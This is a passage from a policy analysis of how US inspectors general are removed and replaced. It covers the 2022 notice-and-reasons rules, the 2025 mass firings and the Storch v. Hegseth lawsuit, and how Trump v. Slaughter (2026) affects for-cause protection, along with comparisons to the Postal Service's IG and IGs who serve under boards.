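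The committee also dropped a plan to give CIGIE, the IGs' council, its own appropriation from Congress. The decision attracted less attention but became relevant in 2025, when the administration held up the council's money.

Waxman and colleagues stressed that the final Act passed both houses by overwhelming margins. Those votes were on a defense bill that Congress passes every year, so they are weak evidence of how strongly members felt about IGs.

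### President Biden goes first

Biden was the first president to use the new rules. On March 29, 2024, he told Congress that he would remove the IG of the Railroad Retirement Board, which pays pensions to railroad workers. According to the Congressional Research Service, his letter used the old phrase about "fullest confidence" but also gave a reason. CIGIE's Integrity Committee was investigating the IG, and White House lawyers added that it had found credible evidence that the IG had treated staff abusively and tried to impede the investigation. Biden put the IG on leave immediately, citing a threat to legitimate government interests. The IG of the Tennessee Valley Authority took over the office in addition to his own.

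In May 2024 Biden gave notice that he would replace the Commerce Department's acting IG with an official from the Interior Department's IG office. The House Science Committee's Republican chair and senior Democrat had jointly asked for a change after looking into claims that leaders of the Commerce IG's office had mismanaged it and retaliated against whistleblowers.

In both cases someone outside the White House had investigated first, which made the president's reasons easier to believe. Senator Chuck Grassley still complained that the railroad letter lacked detail about the removal and the leave. Interfering with an investigation is a good reason to keep an IG out of the office, but the "legitimate government interests" Biden cited could also cover much weaker reasons.

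The ICIG's statute applies the rules on acting IGs when the IG "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job, and does not mention dismissal. Biden's first case may have helped with this gap, because he relied on the equivalent rules in the general IG law when he filled the railroad post after a removal. A later president who claimed that the rules do not apply to dismissals would have to explain why Biden had followed them.

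### Two sentences on a Friday evening

On the evening of January 24, 2025, in the first week of Trump's second term, White House personnel director Sergio Gor and his deputy, Trent Morse, sent nearly identical emails to IGs across the government. Phyllis Fong, the Agriculture Department's IG since 2002, received one ending her job "effective immediately" because of "changing priorities".

Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* reports that Trump dismissed 17 IGs. He kept only two at cabinet level, Michael Horowitz at the Justice Department and Joseph Cuffari at Homeland Security. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the IGs of the Defense, State and Energy departments were among those dismissed. Trump therefore removed, in one evening, three of the twelve IGs who oversee US intelligence agencies.

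Some of the inspectors general fired in 2025 knew secret agencies well. Robert Storch, the Pentagon's IG, had been Trump's nominee for IG of the National Security Agency, where he served from 2018 to 2022. Cardell Richardson, the State Department's IG, had spent more than six years as IG of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Trump also fired Christi Grimm, whom he had tried to replace in 2020 and who had since become the permanent IG at Health and Human Services.

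Mike Ware, the Small Business Administration's IG and chair of CIGIE, wrote back to the White House that the emails had no legal effect because Trump had not notified Congress. Fong agreed and went to work on Monday. She held several meetings before department staff cut off her network access, took her computer and phone, and deactivated her badge. Other agencies locked out their IGs in the same way.

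Congress wrote the leave rule to stop a president from making the notice period meaningless by sidelining an inspector general during it. The rule never applied, because Trump skipped the notice period.

### What the White House said

The administration gave several explanations. The emails cited changing priorities. The next day Trump told reporters that he did not know the IGs but that "some people thought that some were unfair, some were not doing their job". He also called mass dismissals "a very standard thing to do". A White House statement that month described the IGs as "rogue, partisan bureaucrats who have weaponized the justice system against their political enemies".

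The 2022 Act requires the explanation to identify something the particular IG had done, and none of these did. The claim about standard practice was wrong, since Trump had kept the sitting IGs in 2017. The charge of partisanship is harder to assess because the White House gave no examples. Individual IGs can be biased, but Trump had appointed Ware to the post he was dismissing him from, and several others had worked under presidents of both parties. IGs also cannot prosecute anyone, so an IG who wanted to misuse the justice system would need a prosecutor's cooperation.

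A new president's reasonable interest in working with people he trusts applies most strongly to officials who carry out his policies, which IGs do not do. Grassley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Trump on January 28 to ask for the missing notice and reasons. Trump had not publicly responded when the lawsuit began two weeks later.

### Storch v. Hegseth

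Storch, Fong, Grimm, Richardson, Ware and three other inspectors general sued Trump and the heads of their agencies on February 12, 2025. Their offices had overseen more than $5 trillion in annual spending and about 80 percent of the federal workforce.

The fired inspectors general (IGs) mainly argued that a removal without notice and reasons is void. If so, they were still in office, and their agencies were breaking the law by locking them out. On that basis, the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* accused the agency heads of violating the IG Act, accused them and Trump of exceeding their powers, and, in case those claims failed, asked the court to order officials to stop obstructing the IGs. It also sought a declaration that the plaintiffs still held their posts, an order letting them return, and back pay. The weak point in their argument was that the section on removing IGs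 does not say what happens if a president ignores it.

Government lawyers replied that the president did not have to wait 30 days after notifying Congress before dismissing an IG, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*. That is hard to reconcile with the law, which requires the president to give Congress the reasons "not later than 30 days before the removal". The argument also did little to help Trump, because he had not notified Congress at all. The government's more serious argument was that the law's conditions unconstitutionally limited the president's power to dismiss executive officials.

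Soskin (2025) sided with the president in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, arguing that the Constitution makes removal at will the "overwhelming default rule". He had been the Transportation Department's IG until the January emails, so he was defending his own dismissal. Chuck Schumer and 28 other Senate Democrats filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs.

On February 14, three weeks after the emails, the IGs asked for emergency reinstatement. Judge Ana Reyes, a Biden appointee, refused in a hearing that lasted about ten minutes and threatened to sanction their lawyers if they did not withdraw the request, according to a *New York Times* report summarized in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS Inspector General*. In March she asked the plaintiffs why the public would benefit from reinstating people who might serve only 30 days and spend them on leave. At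 a hearing later that month, she said she was uncomfortable letting a president break the law without consequence.

### Why breaking the law was not enough

Reyes ruled on September 24, 2025, eight months after the dismissals. She found it "obvious" that Trump had violated the Act by giving Congress neither notice nor a rationale, and wrote that the IGs "deserved better from their government". She called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach". But she did not reinstate the IGs, because that required proof of irreparable harm, meaning harm that money or another ordinary legal remedy could not repair. If she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress the proper notice and lawfully remove them 30 days later, and in her view missing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm.

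Her reasoning was sound on the IGs' own losses, but it protected the law's purpose less well, because the notice exists mainly for Congress's benefit. Congress lost its 30 days to question the IGs at more than a dozen agencies. However, it was not a party to the case, and the harm to its oversight did not count as harm to the plaintiffs.

The 2022 rule on leave also strengthened the case for reinstatement somewhat. Unless they were found to pose a threat, the IGs would have spent the 30 days at work with access to their files, which could matter a great deal if an office was close to publishing a sensitive report. But 30 days is short, and several of the agencies already had new nominees waiting.

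If the law had included a for-cause clause and the courts had upheld it, this reasoning would have led to a different result, because Trump could not have removed the reinstated IGs after a month simply by writing a letter. In 2021 the Senate chose to require an explanation rather than a cause, so even IGs who won in court had little to regain.

Reyes did not decide whether the Act was constitutional or whether the government owed the IGs any money. She paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which she expected to favor the president. She described existing limits on his removal power as being "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice", according to Law&Crime.

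After the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026, the two sides reported back to Reyes on July 13. They planned to ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, she told them on July 20 to submit requests by August 3 for a conference on those motions, and to schedule it for the week of August 24. In late July the case was still open, and the IGs had received no back pay. If a court agreed that the removals were void, the back pay could exceed a month's salary, because the government would have owed them pay until it removed them lawfully.

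### Who took over

The rules on acting IGs seem to have worked better than the rules on removal. Government Executive reported that by September 2025 Trump had replaced the acting heads of three IG offices. The law allowed this if the replacements worked in an IG's office. None of these appointments repeated Elliott's in 2020.

But the rules did not stop Trump from replacing an acting IG who had complained to Congress. René Rocque, one of the three, had sent the May 2025 letter about delays at the Education Department. The timing does not prove that Trump replaced Rocque because of the complaint, but other acting IGs could reasonably have concluded that they might lose their jobs if they reported an obstructive agency to Congress.

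The 2022 Act also did little about whom a president may choose as a permanent IG. Between March and May 2025 Trump nominated replacements for four of the eight plaintiffs, and by late September the Senate had confirmed Cheryl Mason for Veterans Affairs. Mason had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary, Doug Collins, whom she now oversaw. For the Labor Department, Trump nominated Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman. In practice only the Senate can enforce the law's rule against political choices, by rejecting a nominee.

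The Senate also confirmed new IGs for the intelligence agencies, with Peter Thomson becoming the CIA's IG and later Fox, Gabbard's former aide, becoming ICIG. A president who can permanently replace an IG with an ally of the agency head has less need to appoint an ally as acting IG. Rules that are strict for temporary appointments and loose for permanent ones are therefore backwards, at least for a post that could last many years.

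### Fewer auditors and a budget hold

IG offices also lost staff whom a court could not reinstate. In August 2025 House Oversight Democrats (2025) wrote to 24 agencies about cuts to their IGs' staff. One office expected to have nearly 16 percent fewer employees than in 2020 once a round of deferred retirements took effect that September. Another told the committee's Democratic staff that it had its lowest number of auditors in decades. The letter came from the president's opponents and did not name those offices, but the figures came from the offices themselves. The 2022 protections do not cover ordinary staff, who do most of an IG's work.

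In 2025 the administration also put CIGIE's funding on hold, as Government Executive noted. The appropriation that the Senate committee dropped in 2021 might not have prevented this, since the White House budget office also controls when agencies can spend appropriated money. But a separate budget line would have made the hold more visible and easier for members of Congress to challenge.

The hold matters for removals because findings by CIGIE's Integrity Committee gave Biden credible reasons for dismissing the railroad IG in 2024. GAO's June 2026 review found that the committee works slowly. When it is slow and poorly funded, bad IGs stay in office longer, and good ones have no quick way to clear their names if a president calls them partisan.

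### New rules at the Pentagon

On September 30, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told generals and admirals in Quantico, Virginia, that he was overhauling how the Pentagon's IG handled complaints. He said the process had been "weaponized" and promised an end to frivolous, repeated and anonymous complaints. House Oversight Democrats demanded documents about the overhaul and quoted experts who called it part of an assault on oversight and whistleblowers.

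Hegseth had a fair concern, since a baseless complaint can hold up an officer's promotion for months, and the officer may never learn who made it. Faster decisions would help both the accused and the complainant. But restricting anonymous complaints would be a serious loss in secret programs, where so few people know the facts that a complaint can easily reveal its author. Hegseth also had a personal interest, because the IG's office was then reviewing his use of the messaging app Signal to discuss a military strike.

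The 2022 Act offers little help here because it protects the IG from sudden dismissal. Hegseth's changes affected what reached the IG, and complaints that people are too afraid to file won't lead to investigations.

### What a new majority could do

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. A week after the election, Jay Lerner, a former IG of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, described IGs as caught between the administration's priorities and the independence the law gives them. He thought the debate over how to fix this was nearing a decisive point (Lerner, 2026, *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs*).

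Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The Senate intelligence committee's proposed seven-day limit on security directions for whistleblowers is subject to the same deadline. A new law would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, so a stronger version of the 2022 Act is unlikely to become law before 2029 unless many Republicans support it.

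The new majorities will be able to do some things without the president. In 2025 House Democrats could only ask Hegseth and other officials for documents, but as committee chairs they will be able to issue subpoenas. They can put conditions on IG budgets in spending bills the administration needs, although Trump could veto those too. A Democratic Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees who come straight from the staff of the official they would oversee. Each refusal would leave an acting IG in charge for longer, so the 2022 rules on who may fill in would matter more than they did in 2025.

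## Can Congress forbid dismissal without cause?

Congress probably cannot forbid dismissal without cause for an inspector general (IG) whom the president appoints, though no court has ruled on the question. It has a better chance of protecting an IG whom a department head appoints, and a good chance of controlling who fills in after a dismissal. The Constitution has rules for appointing officers, but its only rules for removing them concern impeachment. The other rules on removal come from Supreme Court decisions, and in June 2026 the Court gave presidents much more power over the people who work under them.

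### Five cases before *Slaughter*

In the 1880s the Navy tried to save money by discharging a cadet engineer named Perkins. A statute allowed such a discharge only if the cadet had failed an examination or a court-martial had found misconduct. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that when Congress lets a department head appoint an inferior officer, it may also restrict that officer's removal. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) traces the rule back to Justice Joseph Story. Story wrote in 1833 that inferior officers probably held 99 in 100 of the government's well-paid posts.

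*Myers v. United States* (1926) arose after President Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent. A statute required that consent for dismissing postmasters as well as for appointing them. The Court held that the president did not need the Senate's consent to remove an executive officer he had appointed. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that presidents must see that the laws are carried out and so must be able to dismiss people for whom they can no longer take responsibility. But Taft accepted *Perkins* as good law.

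Franklin Roosevelt relied on *Myers* when he fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without citing any of the causes listed in the statute. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Court held that Congress could protect the commissioners because their work was partly legislative and partly judicial and involved "no part of the executive power". Congress later created dozens of agencies on this model.

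*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned independent counsels, whom a panel of judges appointed to investigate and prosecute senior officials. The attorney general could remove one only for good cause. The Court upheld this limit because the counsel was an inferior officer and the limit did not stop the president from doing his constitutional job. *Morrison* is useful to IGs because it upheld a limit on removing an officer whose work, prosecution, is plainly executive.

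In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that protected an agency's single director from dismissal without cause. The Court recognized only two exceptions to the president's power to remove officers. One is for expert commissions without substantial executive power, like the FTC as the Court had described it in 1935. The other is for inferior officers "with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority".

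Garvey concluded ten months later that most IGs fit the exception for inferior officers, and that Congress could therefore probably give them for-cause protection. He warned that the Court's views were still changing.

### What the Court decided in June 2026

President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, in March 2025. He did not accuse her of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds the statute allowed. The Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that these limits were unconstitutional, and it overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him".

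Roberts said the FTC exercises executive power when it makes rules with the force of law, when it enforces them against businesses in its own proceedings, and when it sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. He did not say where executive power ends. He also left open whether Congress may protect the judges of special courts such as the Tax Court from dismissal, and wrote that the Court was not deciding "the fate of officials not before us".

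One passage seems to fit IGs, although Roberts never mentioned them. He wrote that not every office Congress creates comes with executive power, and he cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case on the Federal Election Commission. In that case the Court had said that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" might merely help Congress to legislate. Roberts's passage had only five votes, because Justice Clarence Thomas did not join that part of the opinion. Roberts's examples were also very different from a government watchdog: the Boy Scouts of America, a society of florists and Georgetown University, all of which have charters from Congress.

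On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court relied on the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", dating to the First and Second Banks of the United States. IGs have no comparable history. Their closest equivalent in the early republic was the Comptroller of the Treasury, who checked the government's accounts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her *Slaughter* dissent that President Thomas Jefferson believed he had "no right to interfere in the least" with the comptroller's work. But Roberts noted that James Madison had wanted the comptroller to serve a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President". This history supports letting an auditor work without interference, but it does little to show that Congress may forbid the president to dismiss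 one.

The most important gap in the ruling for IGs is whether it covers inferior officers. *Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar 2026) argued that the ruling is best read as covering only principal officers. The Court had agreed to decide whether to overrule *Humphrey's*, which was about principal officers, and Justice Neil Gorsuch described the holding in those terms in his concurrence. However, Roberts wrote mostly of "subordinates", a broader word. In earlier removal cases he had taken care to set aside inferior officers or the civil service, and this time he did not. Sotomayor noted that at the hearing the government had not denied that its logic extended to inferior officers. She also doubted that Roberts's reasoning could stop at principal officers, since he had quoted Madison on a "chain of dependence" that runs from the lowest officers up to the president.

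### Principal or inferior?

After *Slaughter*, an IG's lawyers would first have to show that the IG is an inferior officer. A Senate-confirmed officer can still be inferior. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Court looked mainly at whether Senate-confirmed officials direct and supervise the officer's work "at some level".

The Supreme Court treats an agency head's "general supervision" of an IG as real supervision, and the head can discipline an IG for misconduct. The attorney general also oversees the arrests and searches that many IGs' investigators carry out. But the agency head usually cannot stop an inquiry or change a report, and only the president can dismiss IGs like the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG).

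Courts have sometimes found that a small amount of unsupervised power is too much for an inferior officer. Garvey described an appeals court ruling that one such power made an arbitrator a principal officer. Two months after his study, the Supreme Court found in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) that patent judges had too much authority for inferior officers because no superior could review their decisions.

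But an IG's report, unlike the decisions of the arbitrator and the patent judges, binds nobody, and an agency head who dislikes it can decline to act on it. The head can therefore stay in control of the agency without the power to overrule the IG. This makes "inferior officer" the better description, and Garvey reached the same conclusion for most IGs.

Some of the rules that weaken IGs in secret agencies also strengthen the legal case for protecting them from dismissal without cause. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) can halt an ICIG inquiry, and the defense secretary can direct the Pentagon IG's work in sensitive areas. Both IGs are therefore more closely supervised, and more clearly inferior officers, than an IG in a civilian department whose head has no such power. If Congress repealed the DNI's power to halt inquiries, the ICIG could investigate more freely, but for-cause protection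 would be harder to defend in court.

### Does an inspector general wield executive power?

An IG's lawyers could also argue that the job involves no executive power at all. IGs cannot do any of the three things Roberts listed for the FTC: make rules, decide cases against private parties or sue to enforce the laws their agencies administer. They can issue subpoenas and ask a court to enforce them, but so can Congress, as Garvey noted.

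The powers in *Buckley* also resemble an IG's. They included conducting audits and field investigations, reporting apparent violations to law enforcement and publishing studies. The Court considered these the kind of work that Congress might give to one of its own committees. In 2006 the executive branch's own Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) wrote that an IG only reports and recommends, and that directing an agency's officials is the agency head's job.

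The *Slaughter* opinion contains two serious obstacles to this argument. In criticizing *Humphrey's*, Roberts called both investigative and prosecutorial powers "quintessentially executive". He was discussing an agency that investigates businesses to enforce the law against them, so an IG could try to distinguish the remark. But IGs also investigate contractors and other private parties, and often pass their findings to prosecutors. Garvey cited figures from the IGs' own council showing that their investigations led to 4,749 indictments or similar charges in fiscal year 2017.

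Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions but may not "foist" them on the president. Unlike GAO, which belongs to Congress, an IG works inside an executive agency, has a right to its records and advises its head. If an IG claimed to be purely an aid to Congress, critics could reply that Congress should move the office to the legislative branch, where it would lose much of its inside access.

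The argument from Congress's needs is also in tension with the argument about rank. A lawyer would stress the agency head's supervision to prove that an IG is an inferior officer, but would stress the IG's work for Congress to prove that an IG has no executive power. Both descriptions are true because IGs report to both the agency head and Congress, but the government's lawyers could quote each description against the other.

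Garvey also raised the possibility that IGs are ordinary employees, not officers. Officers exercise "significant authority" under federal law, and the Court has suggested that people who only make recommendations do not. In 2018 a federal trial judge ruled that the IGs who sit on their council's Integrity Committee are not officers in that role. If that were true of IGs generally, *Slaughter* would be less of a threat. But that seems unlikely to be true of the ICIG, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent and who has wide freedom to choose what to investigate.

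### What arrest powers would change

The House bill would let the ICIG's investigators make arrests and execute warrants, which would weaken the argument that the ICIG has no executive power. OLC wrote in 1990 that it had "no doubt" that making arrests and executing search warrants are significant authority. A court might be less strict, since Capitol Police officers, who work for Congress, and even private citizens can make some arrests. But the ICIG would look much less like an arm of a congressional committee if its staff carried guns and searched homes.

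The powers would do less to weaken the argument that the ICIG is an inferior officer, because an inferior officer can hold executive power, as the independent counsel in *Morrison* did. Congress could limit this effect further by letting the attorney general supervise and suspend the powers, as with other IGs.

The power to set binding procedures for other IGs, which the ICIG has also requested, could be just as risky. The exception in *Seila Law* is for officers with no "administrative authority", and setting binding rules for a dozen offices is closer to such authority than anything the ICIG does now.

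Neither power is worth much constitutional risk if Congress also wants for-cause protection. The ICIG's office has a modest caseload and can still ask the Justice Department and other agencies to make arrests. If Congress does not plan to add such protection, it has little constitutional reason to withhold arrest powers, because the president can already dismiss the ICIG at will.

### It matters who appoints

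*Perkins* concerned an officer whom a department head could appoint. The Court reasoned that if Congress may let a department head make the appointment, it may also set terms for removing the officer. The president appoints the ICIG, the CIA's IG and the IGs of the cabinet departments, so the rule in *Perkins* does not directly cover them.

*Myers* is a closer precedent but less helpful. A postmaster was also an inferior officer, as Bednar pointed out, but the president had appointed Myers with the Senate's consent, and Myers lost. A good reply is that the 1876 law gave the Senate a share in the decision to dismiss, while a for-cause clause would leave the decision with the president and only narrow the grounds. The Congressional Research Service observed that *Myers* did not address such clauses. This distinction might have persuaded the Court before June 2026, but it is harder to rely on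 now that Roberts has written that Congress can no more control removal than pardons or vetoes.

Congress could strengthen its legal position by letting the DNI appoint the ICIG and dismiss the ICIG only for cause. The president could order a dismissal and replace a DNI who refused, but the next DNI would still need cause. Even this protection might fail, because after *Slaughter* a president might claim the power to dismiss such an officer directly, as the Congressional Research Service noted. Letting the DNI appoint the ICIG could also produce a more timid IG, because the person most likely to be embarrassed by an inquiry would choose who conducts it.

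Some IGs serve under a board instead of a single head. Garvey doubted in 2021 that Congress could protect these IGs from dismissal without cause if the board members were protected too, because the Court had rejected two layers of protection in 2010. *Slaughter* has probably removed the members' protection on most boards.

If Congress added a for-cause clause and the Court struck it down, the IG's office and its duty to inform Congress would survive. Roberts noted that when the Court finds a removal limit unconstitutional, it usually strikes only that limit and leaves the rest of the law in force. Congress would be wise to keep the clause separate from the notice rule, so that a court could strike one without the other.

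### Two dismissed officials win in court

The administration has already asked courts to extend *Slaughter* to lower officials. It lost both cases described here, although neither involved an IG.

Mary Comans was the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, where she oversaw about 450 people and a budget of roughly $45 billion. The government fired her in February 2025 while officials publicly accused her of making "egregious payments" for migrants' hotels in New York. It formally cited only the president's power under Article II of the Constitution. The government argued that her duties were so important that the president had to be able to dismiss her at will. It also argued that *Slaughter* applied to every officer with executive power, with exceptions only for functions traditionally handled outside the executive branch.

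Judge Michael Nachmanoff rejected this on July 21, 2026, in *Comans v. Executive Office of the President*. He wrote that *Slaughter* "had nothing to say about inferior officers" and that *Perkins* still bound him. He declared that the government had violated Comans's right to due process and ordered a hearing where she could clear her name. Nachmanoff doubted that she was an officer at all. Baker, Bednar and Amy Wildermuth argued in their article that she was one, because agency rules let her approve certain disaster costs, but they conceded that the question was close. This shows how unpredictable these classifications are, even for someone running a large budget.

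The second case was a harder test. Maurene Comey had been a federal prosecutor in New York for nearly ten years when the Justice Department, also citing Article II, fired her by email in July 2025. She alleged that it had really fired her because her father, the former FBI director James Comey, was an enemy of the president, or because officials assumed she shared his politics. The government replied that Congress cannot limit the removal of prosecutors, because they exercise powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone.

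In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Furman (2026) ruled for Comey on October 26. He wrote that the government's argument "flies in the face of nearly two centuries of Supreme Court precedent". He granted her nominal reinstatement and back pay up to December 20, 2025, because he inferred that she had taken another job on that date. If Congress can protect a prosecutor from dismissal without cause, it is hard to see why an IG's executive powers, which are much weaker, should prevent it from protecting an IG.

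But both cases offer IGs only limited support. The attorney general appoints federal prosecutors, and the agency's head had selected Comans, so both cases fit *Perkins* in a way that a case about the ICIG would not. Both judges also stressed that lower courts must follow existing precedent, which the Supreme Court does not have to do. Baker and colleagues defended *Perkins* partly on the ground that a superior can override an inferior officer's decisions. A superior can override a financial officer or a prosecutor, but Congress created IGs so that the agency head could not override their findings.

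The dispute will probably reach higher courts. A federal appeals court was due in the fall of 2026 to consider the firing of two immigration judges, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. The deadline for appealing Furman's decision falls no earlier than late December 2026. Dismissed federal employees normally have to go first to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose own members now serve at the president's pleasure. The board has accepted the government's view and held that Article II leaves it without jurisdiction over the removal of inferior officers.

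These cases matter more directly for the people who work under an IG. Most of them are civil servants with the kind of protection that Comans and Comey relied on. One of them, the deputy, normally takes over when a president dismisses the IG. If courts eventually accept the government's argument, a president could dismiss the IG and then immediately dismiss the deputy.

### Notice, reasons and successors

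The 2022 rules on notice, reasons, leave and acting IGs are milder because they don't require cause for dismissal. The judge in *Storch v. Hegseth* found that President Trump had broken the notice rule but did not decide whether the rule was constitutional.

In 2025, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who headed OLC under George W. Bush, thought the notice rule was probably invalid but that Congress could limit who replaces a dismissed IG. *Slaughter*, decided more than a year later, has strengthened the case against the notice rule but has had little effect on the case for limiting replacements.

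Presidents' lawyers have objected to such rules since 1977. In 2020 the White House told Congress that it was complying only "as a matter of accommodation and presidential prerogative". The government renewed the objection in *Storch*. Eric Soskin's brief supporting the president called removal at will a "default rule", which left the other side some room to argue that Congress could override it. The Supreme Court has since largely ruled out that argument, because Roberts rejected the idea that the removal power is merely a default.

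The dismissed IGs and the Senate Democrats who supported them reply that the notice rule hardly stops a president from doing his job, which was the test in *Morrison*. His reasons need not amount to good cause, so he can always remove an IG after 30 days, and he can put one who poses a threat on leave at once. In 2021 Garvey also thought notice rules appeared permissible, because they burden the president less than a for-cause clause does.

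This answer would probably have been enough under the older cases, but Roberts's comparison of removal to the pardon power weakens it. A law that delayed pardons by 30 days would almost certainly be invalid, even though the prisoner would eventually go free. If removal belongs to the president in the same way, a compulsory wait is hard to defend. The rule that keeps an IG at work during the wait is even harder to defend, because it also controls how the president uses a subordinate he has already decided to dismiss.

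The duty to give reasons is easier to defend without a waiting period. Congress needs information to legislate and routinely requires reports from the executive branch. A president who dismissed an IG and explained why the next day would lose no control over the office. The original 1978 Act required reasons but no waiting period, and Congress could return to that. It would lose the chance to question an IG who is still in office, but Trump denied it that chance in 2025 anyway. The 2022 requirement for detailed, case-specific reasons is harder to defend, because if a judge could reinstate an IG when the reasons were inadequate, the requirement would begin to work like a for-cause clause.

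The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. But those rules govern agencies' decisions about the public, not the president's decisions about staff, so the point is of limited help.

The limits on successors have a different legal basis, because they leave the president free to dismiss any inspector general and affect only who gets the job next. The Constitution gives Congress and the Senate a large part in that choice. Apart from temporary appointments while the Senate is in recess, a president's power to fill a Senate-confirmed post on an acting basis comes from statutes, and Congress can attach conditions to a power it grants.

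Roberts wrote that Congress may not "saddle" a president with people he cannot work with. The 2022 law lets the president pass over the deputy and choose a senior employee from any IG's office, and he can nominate someone else for the permanent post at any time. These options weaken the objection that the limits force him to work with a deputy he did not choose. The requirement to give Congress 30 days' notice before replacing whoever is running the office is harder to defend, because it makes the president wait to dismiss an acting IG. A court that struck down the main notice rule would have trouble upholding this one.

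### Where each limit stands

| Limit | Best argument for it | Standing after *Slaughter* |
|---|---|---|
| For-cause protection for an IG whom the president appoints | An IG is a supervised inferior officer who cannot regulate or decide anything | Probably invalid; *Perkins* does not directly cover it, and no court has ruled |
| For-cause protection for an IG whom a department head appoints | *Perkins* allows it, and trial judges followed *Perkins* in July and October 2026 | Valid under current precedent, but the Supreme Court could change that |
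| 30 days' notice before removal | The president still gets his way, after a short delay | In doubt, and probably invalid; undecided in *Storch* |
| Keeping the IG at work during the notice period | Without it, notice tells Congress little; the president can make an exception for a threat | At least as doubtful as the notice rule |
| Written reasons, with no waiting period | Congress needs information, and the president gives up no control | Probably valid, unless courts start judging whether the reasons are good enough |
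| Acting IGs must come from IG offices | The president's power to name acting officials comes mostly from Congress | Probably valid |
| 30 days' notice before replacing an acting IG | It stops a president from quickly installing a friendlier official | In doubt, for the same reason as the main notice rule |

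## How are other watchdogs protected?

Several watchdogs have protections against removal that do not depend on a president's restraint. In the United States, a board or Congress decides whether they stay. Abroad, removing one may require a parliamentary vote or a stated cause. The American watchdogs are hard to dismiss but see few secrets. The foreign ones see far more, though some are easier to remove than their statutes suggest.

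### Ten signatures at the Postal Service

The inspector general (IG) of the US Postal Service probably has the strongest protection against dismissal of any IG in the executive branch. Nine Governors direct the Postal Service. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent, and no more than five may belong to one party. Until 2022 the Governors alone chose the IG. Under Title 39 of the U.S. Code, the choice now requires a majority of the Governors and a majority of the Postal Regulatory Commission, which regulates the service.

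The IG serves a seven-year term and can be removed only for cause, with the written agreement of at least seven Governors and three commissioners. The president has no formal part in either decision. Because of the party limit, any seven Governors must include at least two from outside the president's party.

Removing the IG also requires the agreement of seven Governors, however many seats are filled. When Krishnamoorthi (2026), a House Democrat, wrote to the Governors in August, he addressed only six people. If they were the only Governors in office, nobody could lawfully have removed the IG that month. A president who fired unfriendly Governors would therefore make the IG harder to remove until the Senate confirmed replacements.

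A president could still fill the USPS board with allies over time. *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards* (Heckman and Wagner, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration had nominated only Republicans. The Senate was still considering several nominees on November 19, according to *USPS Board Nominations Face Scrutiny as Senate Weighs Lame-Duck Confirmations* (Kroesen, 2026).

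The current IG, Tammy Hull, has recently examined work that President Trump ordered in his March 31, 2026, executive order on elections. *USPS confirms internal probe into whistleblower's mail voting allegations* (Knutson and Rivas, 2026) reports that a whistleblower later warned that the Postal Service's rush to carry out the order could keep voters from receiving ballots, and that Hull's office confirmed it was investigating. Hull was still in office in November, when *USPS Watchdog Says It Returned $10 for Every $1 Spent* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarized her latest report to Congress. Her staying in office is only mild evidence that the protection works, because there is no public sign that anyone tried to remove her.

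Hull may have less protection than the statute appears to give her. The Governors appointed her on November 29, 2018, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Our Inspector General*, so her seven-year term ended in November 2025. Unless the Governors and commissioners have renewed it, she is serving past its end, and the statute does not specify whether the for-cause rule still covers her.

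The Postal Service has a secrecy exception much like the Pentagon's. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, its Governors can direct or stop an audit that requires sensitive information about intelligence, undercover operations or other listed subjects.

### Two-thirds of a board

The same part of the U.S. Code covers IGs at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the National Labor Relations Board and many other agencies. The agency's head appoints the IG. If the head is a board or commission, two-thirds of its members must agree in writing to remove the IG. The board does not need cause, but it must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons.

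This protection depends on the board members' own job security, which *Slaughter* has weakened. A president who can dismiss most of them might leave one or two loyal members, who could then claim to be two-thirds of the board. *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission* (Gardenswartz, 2026) reports that the commission lost its last three members to dismissal or resignation in July 2026. With no commissioners left, nobody could remove the IG under the two-thirds rule, but nobody could act on the IG's recommendations either. A president might also claim the power to dismiss the IG directly.

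The Federal Reserve's IG is in a better position, because the Supreme Court upheld its governors' protection in June 2026.

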